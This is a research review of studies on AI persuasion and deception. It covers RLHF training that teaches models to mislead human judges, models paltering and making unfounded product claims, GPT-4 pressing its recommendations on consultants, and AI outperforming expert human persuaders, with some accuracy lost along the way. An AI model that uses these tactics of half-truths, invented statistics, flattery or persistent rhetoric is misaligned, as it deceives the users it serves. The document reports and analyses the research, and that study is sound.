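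In one example, a half-truth about cultured meat, a model cited a scientific study for an 82–87% cut in greenhouse gas emissions but left out that such a cut is not yet technically feasible.

In an experiment with 602 people, the deceptive arguments were substantially more persuasive when they opposed what a participant already thought. This may be partly because someone who already agrees has less room to shift toward the argument. Participants who knew little about a topic shifted their views especially far when the argument manipulated information or exploited uncertainty. This fits the earlier account of half-truths, since readers who know little are less likely to notice a missing fact.

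The researchers also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. These readers often doubted particular statistics but accepted the argument anyway, because the story around the numbers was coherent. This finding needs testing with more readers, but it suggests that doubting a number does not always undo the impression it helped to create.

The eight strategies mix half-truths with lies, such as inventing a study or an expert's statement, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of misleading with true facts. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) provides separate evidence of this effect. In that paper, a model constrained to tell the truth still raised belief in conspiracy theories, apparently by paltering (misleading with true statements).

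### Training on approval

In JANUS the goal came from an institution, and in Yeo and colleagues' experiment the researchers permitted deception. Misleading answers can also be a side effect of post-training, even when nobody asks for them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. People can reward only what looks right to them, so when a wrong answer looks right, training strengthens whatever made it convincing.

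Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge whether the answers were correct, and 10 students who could program to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

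| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose in all three cases, but the output barely became more correct. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong output misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the models to mislead people.

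Some of the misleading answers used passages picked from the text to support the wrong choice. Others contained invented statistics or subtle errors of reasoning. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed every test the human judges ran. The judges' time limits probably made them easier to mislead, though many real users spend no longer than three minutes on an answer.

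*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. After training, the share of answers claiming that a product had the feature a customer wanted rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information about it. The probabilities that the models assigned to these claims had not deteriorated in the same way, which suggests that training made what the models told customers depend less on those estimates.

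Besides false or unfounded claims, Liang and colleagues counted paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, such as describing a fund's strong past returns without its high risks. After training, paltering became 57.8% more frequent in the shopping test, the largest rise of the four kinds of misleading language they tracked. It also became the most harmful kind. Before training, paltering and unverified claims reduced the quality of buyers' decisions by similar amounts. Afterwards, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale, while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same, at 0.53.

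The shopping test was designed to encourage misleading answers, and the increases were much smaller elsewhere. Paltering rose by about 8% in a test covering 100 kinds of AI assistant and by about 4% on political questions. The researchers also told larger commercial models to serve both the user and an institution whose interests conflicted with the user's. All four kinds of misleading language increased, which agrees with the JANUS results.

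Counts of half-truths are uncertain. Liang and colleagues used a language model to label the answers, and compared its labels with those of human raters. Agreement among the raters was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of raters agreed. Its counts are therefore less reliable for subtle cases than for blatant ones, though the subtle cases matter most for distinguishing half-truths from honest summaries.

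### When users push back

In a working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied what happened when management consultants challenged a language model's answers that they doubted. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, says the consultants, from Boston Consulting Group, used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that 244 consultants took part. Walsh reports that 72 tried to check the model's output, and these are probably a subset of the 244. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

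Walsh recounts that GPT-4 tended to respond to consultants' questions and objections by defending its original recommendation. It first supplied more statistics and analysis. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges it used a wider range of appeals, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch. State of AI, a consultant's website, lists one especially misleading tactic from the study, in which GPT-4 superficially corrected an error but kept the conclusion that had rested on it.

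Models can also distort through volume. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes how the model flooded users with data and analyses they had not requested, which could lead them to override their own judgement. Even if every added figure is accurate, this changes what JANUS calls emphasis, because the evidence for the recommendation takes up more and more of the conversation while the objection stays the same length.

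The study documents how the model replied, which is evidence that the model tends to use such rhetoric. It is weaker evidence that the rhetoric works, because a consultant who kept the model's recommendation might have kept it anyway. The blogger Stephen Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may have had no single correct answer, in which case the model was not necessarily wrong to defend its recommendation. The second objection matters more to whether the model misled anyone. If several brands were reasonable investments, the model's persistence alone doesn't show that the consultants received a false impression, although a false correction still would.

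Other models, in other settings, make the opposite mistake and give in too easily. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models gave way to a user's full rebuttal 56.1% of the time on average, and casual objections with no reasoning could be even more effective. Training on human approval could plausibly encourage both habits, since people tend to like confident answers and agreement. Either habit makes a user's challenge a poor test of the original answer, because the model may stick to a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

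## Persuasion contests between AI and people

JANUS did not compare models with people. Most experiments that do so test ordinary persuasion, about public policy or charitable giving, and don't tell either side to mislead. In studies up to early 2025, models and people were about equally persuasive. In a more demanding set of experiments that ended in May 2026, models were more persuasive than every group of people they faced, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

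### Rough parity in the early studies

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines the results of seven studies into one estimate. The researchers screened 112 records to find these studies, which compared models directly with human persuaders and reported enough data to use. The studies had 17,422 participants in total and made 12 comparisons, using models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

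The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. On average, models did better than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the lead would be half a point, with an interval from about −1 to 2 points.

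The results behind this average vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. They tested three possible causes: the model used, whether people had a conversation or read a single message, and the subject. None made a significant difference on its own. Together, they accounted for about 82% of the real variation, and models did better compared with human persuaders in conversations than in single messages.

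That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and every comparison with Claude used conversations, so the effect of the model is hard to separate from the effect of the format. Each of the seven studies also had a different combination of model, format and subject, and the combined analysis had six adjustable numbers, so it would have fitted most patterns well. It also implies that GPT-3 models persuade better than GPT-4 models when the other factors are equal, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn of this danger themselves.

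The studies also differed in what they measured and which human writers they compared the models with. In two comparisons about vaccination, people rated how effective a message seemed, not whether it changed their minds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, one of the seven studies, found that messages by models and by laypeople shifted opinions about equally, and notes that political consultants might have written better ones. Another of the seven used real campaign advertisements as the human-written messages.

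An older model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, also competed well against experienced debaters. *This House Debates AI* entered it in 100 written debates against 20 people. It won 51.2% of the debates and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. Five raters judged the quality of each debate, but people can rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it.

### Newer models, and a contest with equal arguments

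Models have improved since most of these studies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models that were current in August 2025. Some participants chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate arguing for immigration. Compared with a control group, the share of people who supported the tuition policy was 20.3 percentage points higher after a chat and 13.5 points higher after the video, and all four models did better than the video. These figures count supporters, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 agreement scale.

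Chen's earlier study, which was part of the meta-analysis, used a similar set-up with an older Claude model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The change suggests that newer models are more persuasive, though the two studies had different participants. The newer result doesn't show that a model would beat a person in conversation, because the models were compared with one-minute videos. The models typed a median of 614 words and could answer objections, whereas a video that long holds perhaps 150 words and can't answer any. A campaign deciding how to spend its budget would still find the comparison useful, since it would otherwise buy advertisements.

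Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, arranged a more even contest. Walter tried to move participants toward the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration. They chatted with GPT-4o, chatted with another participant who could earn a $1 bonus for persuading them, or read a text. The model, the human persuaders and the text all had the same list of arguments. The human persuaders could depart from it, but Walter told them not to lie.

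GPT-4o, an ordinary person and a page of text each reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. Each group had about 280 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, GPT-4o did no better than the other two when a shared list removed one of AI's supposed main advantages, its larger stock of facts.

### Four experiments with stronger opponents

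Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave the human side much more help in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, revised November). The paper reports four preregistered experiments in which persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations.

The first three experiments used statements about ten British policy questions, including whether to keep the monarchy, admit more immigrants or raise the state pension age. Each statement proposed a policy and included a drawback, such as more people in demanding jobs having to work into their late 60s if the pension age rose. Participants rated their agreement before and after a text conversation, using three questions scored from 0 to 100. A web application randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation, in which an AI discussed something non-political.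 Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. A typical conversation took six turns and 14 minutes.

The researchers recruited ordinary people as persuaders through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They also ran a four-round persuasion tournament and brought its winners back for the main experiment. The third group were debaters from world championship debating, who later returned for coaching. The fourth group were 19 canvassers hired from a British fundraising firm, who had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations.

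| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | No selection for skill | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Four tournament rounds | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About five practice conversations each, lasting 1.5 hours in total | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | The same, plus a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 5.9 |

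The experts had good financial reasons to try hard. Canvassers earned £140 an hour, compared with about £12 for the people they were trying to persuade, and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners. Bonuses for experts reached £1,000. Experts could also choose their issues and research them in advance. The debaters practiced with real participants but received no feedback on how persuasive they had been.

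AI was still more persuasive than every group, by more than chance would explain. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points more than the control conversation did. AI moved people 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5), so its effect relative to the control was close to 13 points, almost twice theirs.

Skill and preparation seem to matter. AI's lead over the elite debaters was slightly more than half its lead over random laypeople. The debaters also came closer to AI than the canvassers did, despite the canvassers' thousands of conversations, possibly because debaters are used to arguing about public policy, while canvassers mostly ask for donations.

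### Checks on the result

AI's lead could be misleading if dropout rates differed between conversations with AI and with humans. Around 5% of participants matched with a partner did not give a final rating, and in the first two experiments the rate was lower for AI than for humans. If the people who dropped out with a human persuader were the ones that persuader had moved most, the human average would be too low. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under assumptions about dropout that were as unfavourable to AI as the data allowed, and AI was still more persuasive.

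The researchers also checked whether human persuaders tired, since many held several conversations in a row. The persuaders' results did not get worse as they went on. Participants waited longer for a human partner than for an AI, but this did not explain the gap either.

None of the study's 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded AI's average effect. Individual estimates are useful because a group average could easily hide a few brilliant persuaders, but they are also much less certain. If people's changes of opinion typically vary by 20 points, a persuader's average over 50 conversations could be off by 5 or 6 points in either direction, about as much as AI's lead over the canvassers. The study's main statistical model reduces this noise by pulling individual estimates towards the average, which keeps a lucky run from looking like talent but can also hide real talent. The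 finding is therefore good evidence that people who can match AI are rare, but weaker evidence that there are none.

### Why coaching did not close the gap

The debaters may have lost only because they were new to this kind of contest. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave them a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them a record of their past conversations, what the AI would have said at key moments and, for the first time, how persuasive they had been.

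The coaching increased the human persuaders' effect by an estimated 1.0 percentage point, which could be due to chance. AI still led by 4.1 percentage points.

The most likely explanation is that coaching could improve what the debaters said but not how much they could say in the time available. Coached debaters tied with an AI that the researchers limited to human speed and message length. A debater who has seen the AI's best reply still has to remember it, adapt it and type it while the other person waits.

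This makes the contest look less like a test of a mysterious talent for influence. The humans' tie is also less reassuring, because people who use AI to persuade others have no reason to slow it down.

### Raising money for Save the Children

People give up little by changing an opinion, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or to an AI that discussed something unrelated. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus they had earned from the study.

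People who talked to Claude gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than people who talked to a canvasser, or nearly 15 pence more each. AI increased donations over the control group by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. The June version of the paper reported a difference between AI and canvassers of 10.8 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 15.1, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction. In that version, AI persuaded more people to give and raised the average gift among those who gave.

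The researchers had told Claude to use only one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants still rated it above the canvassers on all seven strategies the researchers asked about, including appeals to emotion and help with planning how to give. They also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Ratings given after a conversation may partly reflect whether it succeeded, since people who have just donated might think better of whoever asked them. Even so, these ratings provide no evidence that the AI's advantage was limited to facts or that the canvassers seemed warmer.

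A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a stated opinion, but this one required little of participants. The money was a bonus from the researchers, and nobody had to enter card details or commit to a monthly payment, as donors to street fundraisers often do. When the researchers offered participants another £1 months later, they could no longer detect the effect.

### Persuading people and misleading them

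These contests show that AI is skilled at persuasion. If the models had lost to random laypeople, the argument that AI could mislead people better than humans can would be much weaker. But their win does not prove that argument, because an honest adviser could move someone 13 points just as a skilled liar could.

The topics make it hard to tell which of these the AI resembled. Whether Britain should keep the monarchy depends partly on values, so a participant's final opinion can't be checked against a correct answer. Someone who became more willing to raise the pension age may have learned how much pensions cost, or may have heard about the cost but not about the hardship that raising the age would cause. The AI and human persuaders each argued for one side, so participants had reason to expect a selective account from either.

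Hackenburg and colleagues argue that, to judge how AI persuasion affects society, it should be compared with the persuasion it replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. If an AI that gave mostly accurate facts replaced a misleading leaflet, voters could end up better informed even though the AI was more persuasive. They could end up worse informed if a persuasive but misleading AI replaced a fair leaflet.

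Outside researchers could investigate this more easily if they could read the conversations and look for missing facts. The team has published 24 example transcripts, but only computed measures from the rest. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the work, does not allow the team to release the other transcripts because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

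### Limits of a text chat between strangers

AI's persuasive advantage could shrink in speech if it comes from fitting more into a conversation, because people speak much faster than they type. Meeting in person may also help people build trust. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies that suggest these effects may be small. Those studies found that political messages persuade only slightly better as video than as text, and that attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

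Some evidence suggests that AI does worse by phone. AI Directory's *Study finds AI debt collection callers persuade less than humans* summarises a working paper in which AI callers collected less than human callers from borrowers who had fallen behind on loans. The AI could answer questions but was much less effective at getting people to pay. Repaying a debt costs more than giving away part of a £1 bonus, so the result may be due as much to the higher stakes as to the use of voice.

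The chat software also limited the human persuaders. They could not type while waiting for a reply or paste in text. The ban on pasting prevented them from secretly using AI, but also from using arguments they had prepared. A campaigner answering messages at a desk can normally do both, and might narrow the gap by keeping a file of good answers.

The participants were volunteers who were paid to take part, which gave them a reason to spend 14 minutes on a political conversation that many people would leave. They were also talking to strangers, so the experiments did not test whether AI could be more persuasive than someone they already trusted, such as a doctor or an old friend.

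The contests also didn't include salespeople or politicians. The canvassers come closest to salespeople, but a car seller can offer a discount or arrange a test drive. A politician can make promises and has a reputation that voters already know. Because salespeople and politicians rely on more than typed arguments, AI's lead over debaters and fundraisers is only indirect evidence of how it would do against them.

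## Why many claims persuade, and what happens to accuracy

The coached debaters tied with an AI limited to human speed and message length, which suggests that models are more persuasive than people mainly because they can say more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already found signs of this in a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They compared models with one another instead of with people and checked whether the models' claims were accurate.

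### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Between December 2024 and May 2025, adults in the UK discussed politics by text with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion using a control group and ratings taken before and after the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. The three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

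The researchers used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 fact-checkable claims in the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers checked 198 of the messages, and their results correlated closely with the software's, at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for their accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is less informative about the other models.

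A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by about 3 points more. The gap was similar for GPT-4.5.

### Training, instructions, size and personal details

The researchers varied several things that might make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
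| Choosing replies with a persuasion-scoring model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion-scoring model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Giving the model personal details about the listener | 0.4 |

The researchers tried two ways to increase the persuasiveness of open models, which outsiders can download and train further. One was to train the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this barely changed how persuasive they were. The other used a separate scoring model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

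Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That figure probably refers to the smallest open model in the second experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In the July 2025 version of the paper, the Llama model's effect was about 6 points without the scoring model and 9 points with it. The scoring model made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a highly persuasive model without going through a large AI company or its safeguards.

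Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same conversational training. Size had no clear effect among commercial models, whose developers train them in different and undisclosed ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 did, though both are thought to be considerably larger.

Personalising the messages added no more than one point, whichever method the researchers used. They told some models what the participant thought about the issue and why, and in later experiments also supplied age, gender, education, party and other facts. Earlier work had made personalisation look more promising. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their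 ideology, but those ratings don't show whether anyone changed their opinion.

Every model in the *Science* study could read and respond to the participant's replies, whether or not it had a personal profile. Adding the profile had only a small effect, but adapting to a listener's replies may still help a model persuade.

Instructions mattered more. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which told models only to be as persuasive as they could, moved people 8.3 points. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, or 27% more. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Two well-known techniques, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing, did worse than the basic prompt. The researchers caution that these techniques may work better when people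 use them, for example because listeners may find AI less empathetic.

The prompt that asked for facts also produced the most claims. Given that prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the data fit anything from a very weak relationship to a nearly perfect one.

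### Slowing the AI down

A prompt that asks for facts may also change a model's tone or the length of its messages, so comparing prompts can't isolate the effect of the claims. In a different test, part of the 2026 contests with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders roughly match the length and speed of the debaters' replies before coaching. Those replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words in less than a second.

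When the AI was slower, its lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of turns hardly changed, so shorter exchanges do not explain the lost lead.

When the AI was slower and briefer, participants rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 0 to 100 scale. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and participants found the AI more human. These differences suggest that participants mainly missed the information. Someone who waits a minute and a half for a few sentences may also pay less attention to them. The experiment is strong evidence that length and speed together gave AI its lead, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of everything else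 that changed.

Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their claims better, or gained more from the parts of an argument that a fact-checker doesn't count, such as an appeal to fairness.

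### What thirteen averages can show

Hackenburg and colleagues also plotted average persuasive effect against average number of claims for 13 conditions, which included the groups of human persuaders and the AI models. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions (R² = 0.89). On this scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, so each further claim adds less than the one before.

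When the researchers counted only accurate claims, the figure fell to 75%, making that count the worse predictor. This suggests that inaccurate claims were persuading people too, because if listeners had recognised and ignored them, the count of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

However, the graph has only thirteen points, so both R² values are uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.97 for the first and 0.36 to 0.92 for the second. A persuader who makes many claims also usually makes many accurate ones, so the two counts rise and fall together. The graph is therefore good evidence that persuasion rises with the number of claims, but weaker evidence that the total matters more than the number of accurate claims.

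An R² of 0.89 between conditions also doesn't mean that the number of claims in a conversation would predict how much that participant's views changed. The researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, either. The conditions differed in who was persuading, and a more capable model might make more claims and also choose better examples or answer objections more directly.

Several further results support the researchers' account. The relationship between the number of claims and persuasion was about as strong among the human conditions alone as among the AI ones. The number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference in persuasion between AI and people was small enough to be due to chance. Confident language did not explain the AI's lead, since the AI used fewer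 emphatic words than the people did.

Why a larger number of claims should persuade remains open. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possibilities:

- Each claim may add a little to the case.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing.
- Listeners may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

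If the effects of separate claims add up, a listener who checks and rejects some of them should be persuaded less. If one argument accounts for most of the effect, finding errors in the others would change little. The small effect of personalisation is some evidence against this second possibility, because a model that knows its listener should be better at finding the right argument. But someone's age and party may not reveal which argument that is. If listeners respond to the number of claims itself, even repetitive or irrelevant ones might help persuade them. An experiment could test this by keeping the length of a message fixed and randomly varying how many claims it contains and how different they are.

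Each additional claim may add to the persuasive effect, as it would for the trusting reader in the earlier hundred-fact example, who mistakes selected facts for a random sample. A model that can produce 37 claims in 15 minutes gives such a reader many more chances to make that mistake.

### More claims, less accuracy

Most of the claims in the *Science* study were accurate, with 81% scoring above 50. But accuracy usually fell when models became more persuasive. With the prompt that asked for facts, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

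These shares understate the increase in inaccurate claims, because the total number of claims rose as well. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to identify the conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given their combination of model, prompt, training and personal details. These conversations moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points in the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. So a listener in the most persuasive conversations heard roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about sixteen accurate claims instead of five.

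The same pattern could appear even if falsehoods persuade no better than facts, if persuasion depended on making many claims and models became less accurate when they had to make many. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study with researchers from four universities, suggests in *How do AI models persuade* that models may use up their reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

Suppose a model knows 12 facts that support a position. If it makes 10 claims, all of them can be true. If it makes 25, it needs 13 claims beyond those facts, and if half of those are false, about a quarter of all its claims will be false. The longer list may well be more persuasive, even if its false claims are no more convincing than its true ones.

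The *Science* study allows some comparison of the two explanations. All the figures here are in percentage points:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with the scoring model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
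| Telling a large Llama model to invent information, compared with asking it for facts | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

Giving a model permission to invent information did not make it more persuasive. This is only weak evidence that inaccuracy itself doesn't persuade people, because the instruction made only 2.5% more of the model's claims inaccurate, and so small a change would be unlikely to have a visible effect. When the researchers compared conditions while holding the total number of claims constant, those with more inaccurate claims were also not more persuasive. A model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive, as the open models did when they were trained on persuasive conversations.

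On this evidence, pressure to produce many claims is the better explanation for the fall in accuracy. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly notes that neither the *Science* study nor a *Nature* study published the same day claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive. But even campaigners with no wish to lie could spread more false claims by choosing whatever model and instructions persuade best.

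The fall in accuracy is also not inevitable. In the 2026 contests, every AI persuader was instructed to provide information, but some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

Participants in those contests were hardly more suspicious of partners who made a larger share of inaccurate claims. They rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the correlation between this rating and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Some participants may have noticed an error but thought it was an honest mistake, which the question about lying would miss. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion too, so any errors people noticed did not visibly weaken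 the effect.

Like any count of accurate claims, the accuracy scores miss half-truths. A model that gave 25 true facts for one side and none for the other would score perfectly. The prompt that asked for facts to support an assigned position encouraged this kind of selection. The 19% failure rate therefore measures false statements, and the share of conversations that left a misleading impression could be much higher or lower.

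### Conversations with voters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* study, provides more evidence on the role of facts. Their chatbots discussed election candidates with potential voters in three countries. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief conversations moved people towards the candidate they had liked less. This happened even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

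*AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that when the researchers also prevented a chatbot from using facts and evidence, its persuasive effect fell by more than half. This is more direct evidence than a correlation between claims and persuasion, because the researchers controlled whether the chatbot could use facts. Part of the effect remained, so something other than facts was also persuading people.

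The chatbots in both studies were instructed to be truthful, but their claims were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the studies. They attribute the difference to imbalances in what models "know". It could also depend partly on which candidates and arguments the researchers tested, or on which sources the fact-checking treated as reliable.

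David Rand, a senior researcher on the *Science* study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling in themselves. According to Rand, a model asked for many facts will include weak ones. That would also help explain the difference between sides, since a model with fewer reliable facts for one position would run out of them sooner.

### Invented statistics and personal profiles

Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) tested invented statistics more directly in *Tailored Truths*, though on a very small scale. Each of 33 people took part in four short debates with GPT-4o-mini and read two arguments, one by a person and one by the model. Few people have fixed opinions on the topics, which included space tourism and imported medicines. Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after each debate or argument.

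In one kind of debate, the model simply tried to persuade the participant. In a second, it could invent realistic statistics and sources if it had no genuine ones. In a third, it used the participant's age, profession, personality scores and other details. The fourth combined statistics with personal details. One copy of the model suggested how to appeal to the participant, another supplied statistics to fit that approach, and a third wrote the reply.

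| What participants saw | Share who moved towards the argument | Average shift on the seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, plain instructions | 43% | 0.78 |
| Debate, invented statistics allowed | 44% | 0.82 |
| Debate, personal details | 34% | 0.48 |
| Debate, both methods combined | 51% | 1.15 |
| Text written by a person | 32% | 0.83 |
| Text written by the model | 46% | 0.72 |

Invented statistics alone made almost no difference, and personal details alone appeared to make the model less persuasive. Timm and colleagues noticed that the model given personal details used much of its replies to sympathise with participants and restate their views, which left less room for facts. The invented statistics were sometimes poorly suited to the participant. In a debate about making companies report their effects on the climate, for example, the model quoted the cost to companies, which was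 unlikely to sway someone who supported the rule.

The combined method did best on both measures, perhaps because the model chose statistics that would matter to the listener. But every share in the table has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points, so even the gap between 51% and 32% could be due to chance. In the combined method, three copies of the model also discussed each reply, which might have helped even without personal details or false numbers. No version of the model had to use real statistics, so the experiment can't show whether invented ones persuade people better than real ones.

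## AI and human persuaders arguing for false answers

Some questions have a known answer, unlike the policy issues in the contests with debaters, so a persuader who talks someone into a wrong answer has clearly misled them. In two sets of experiments with such questions, language models misled people more often than ordinary human persuaders did.

### A quiz with bonuses on both sides

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,242 people in the United States to take a quiz or to persuade someone who was taking it. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

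Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some tested general knowledge, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the fictitious "Shiamesh" had no written language. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether petrol in California would be cheaper in two weeks.

For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. They knew which answer was right, except on forecasting questions, where they saw the recent trend instead. Claude was told that lying was acceptable. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

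Everyone earned £5. The 50 most persuasive people and the 75 most accurate quiz takers each received a further £10. These bonuses gave human persuaders a reason to try hard and quiz takers a reason to resist bad advice.

| | Alone | With a person | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a persuader who argued for the right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
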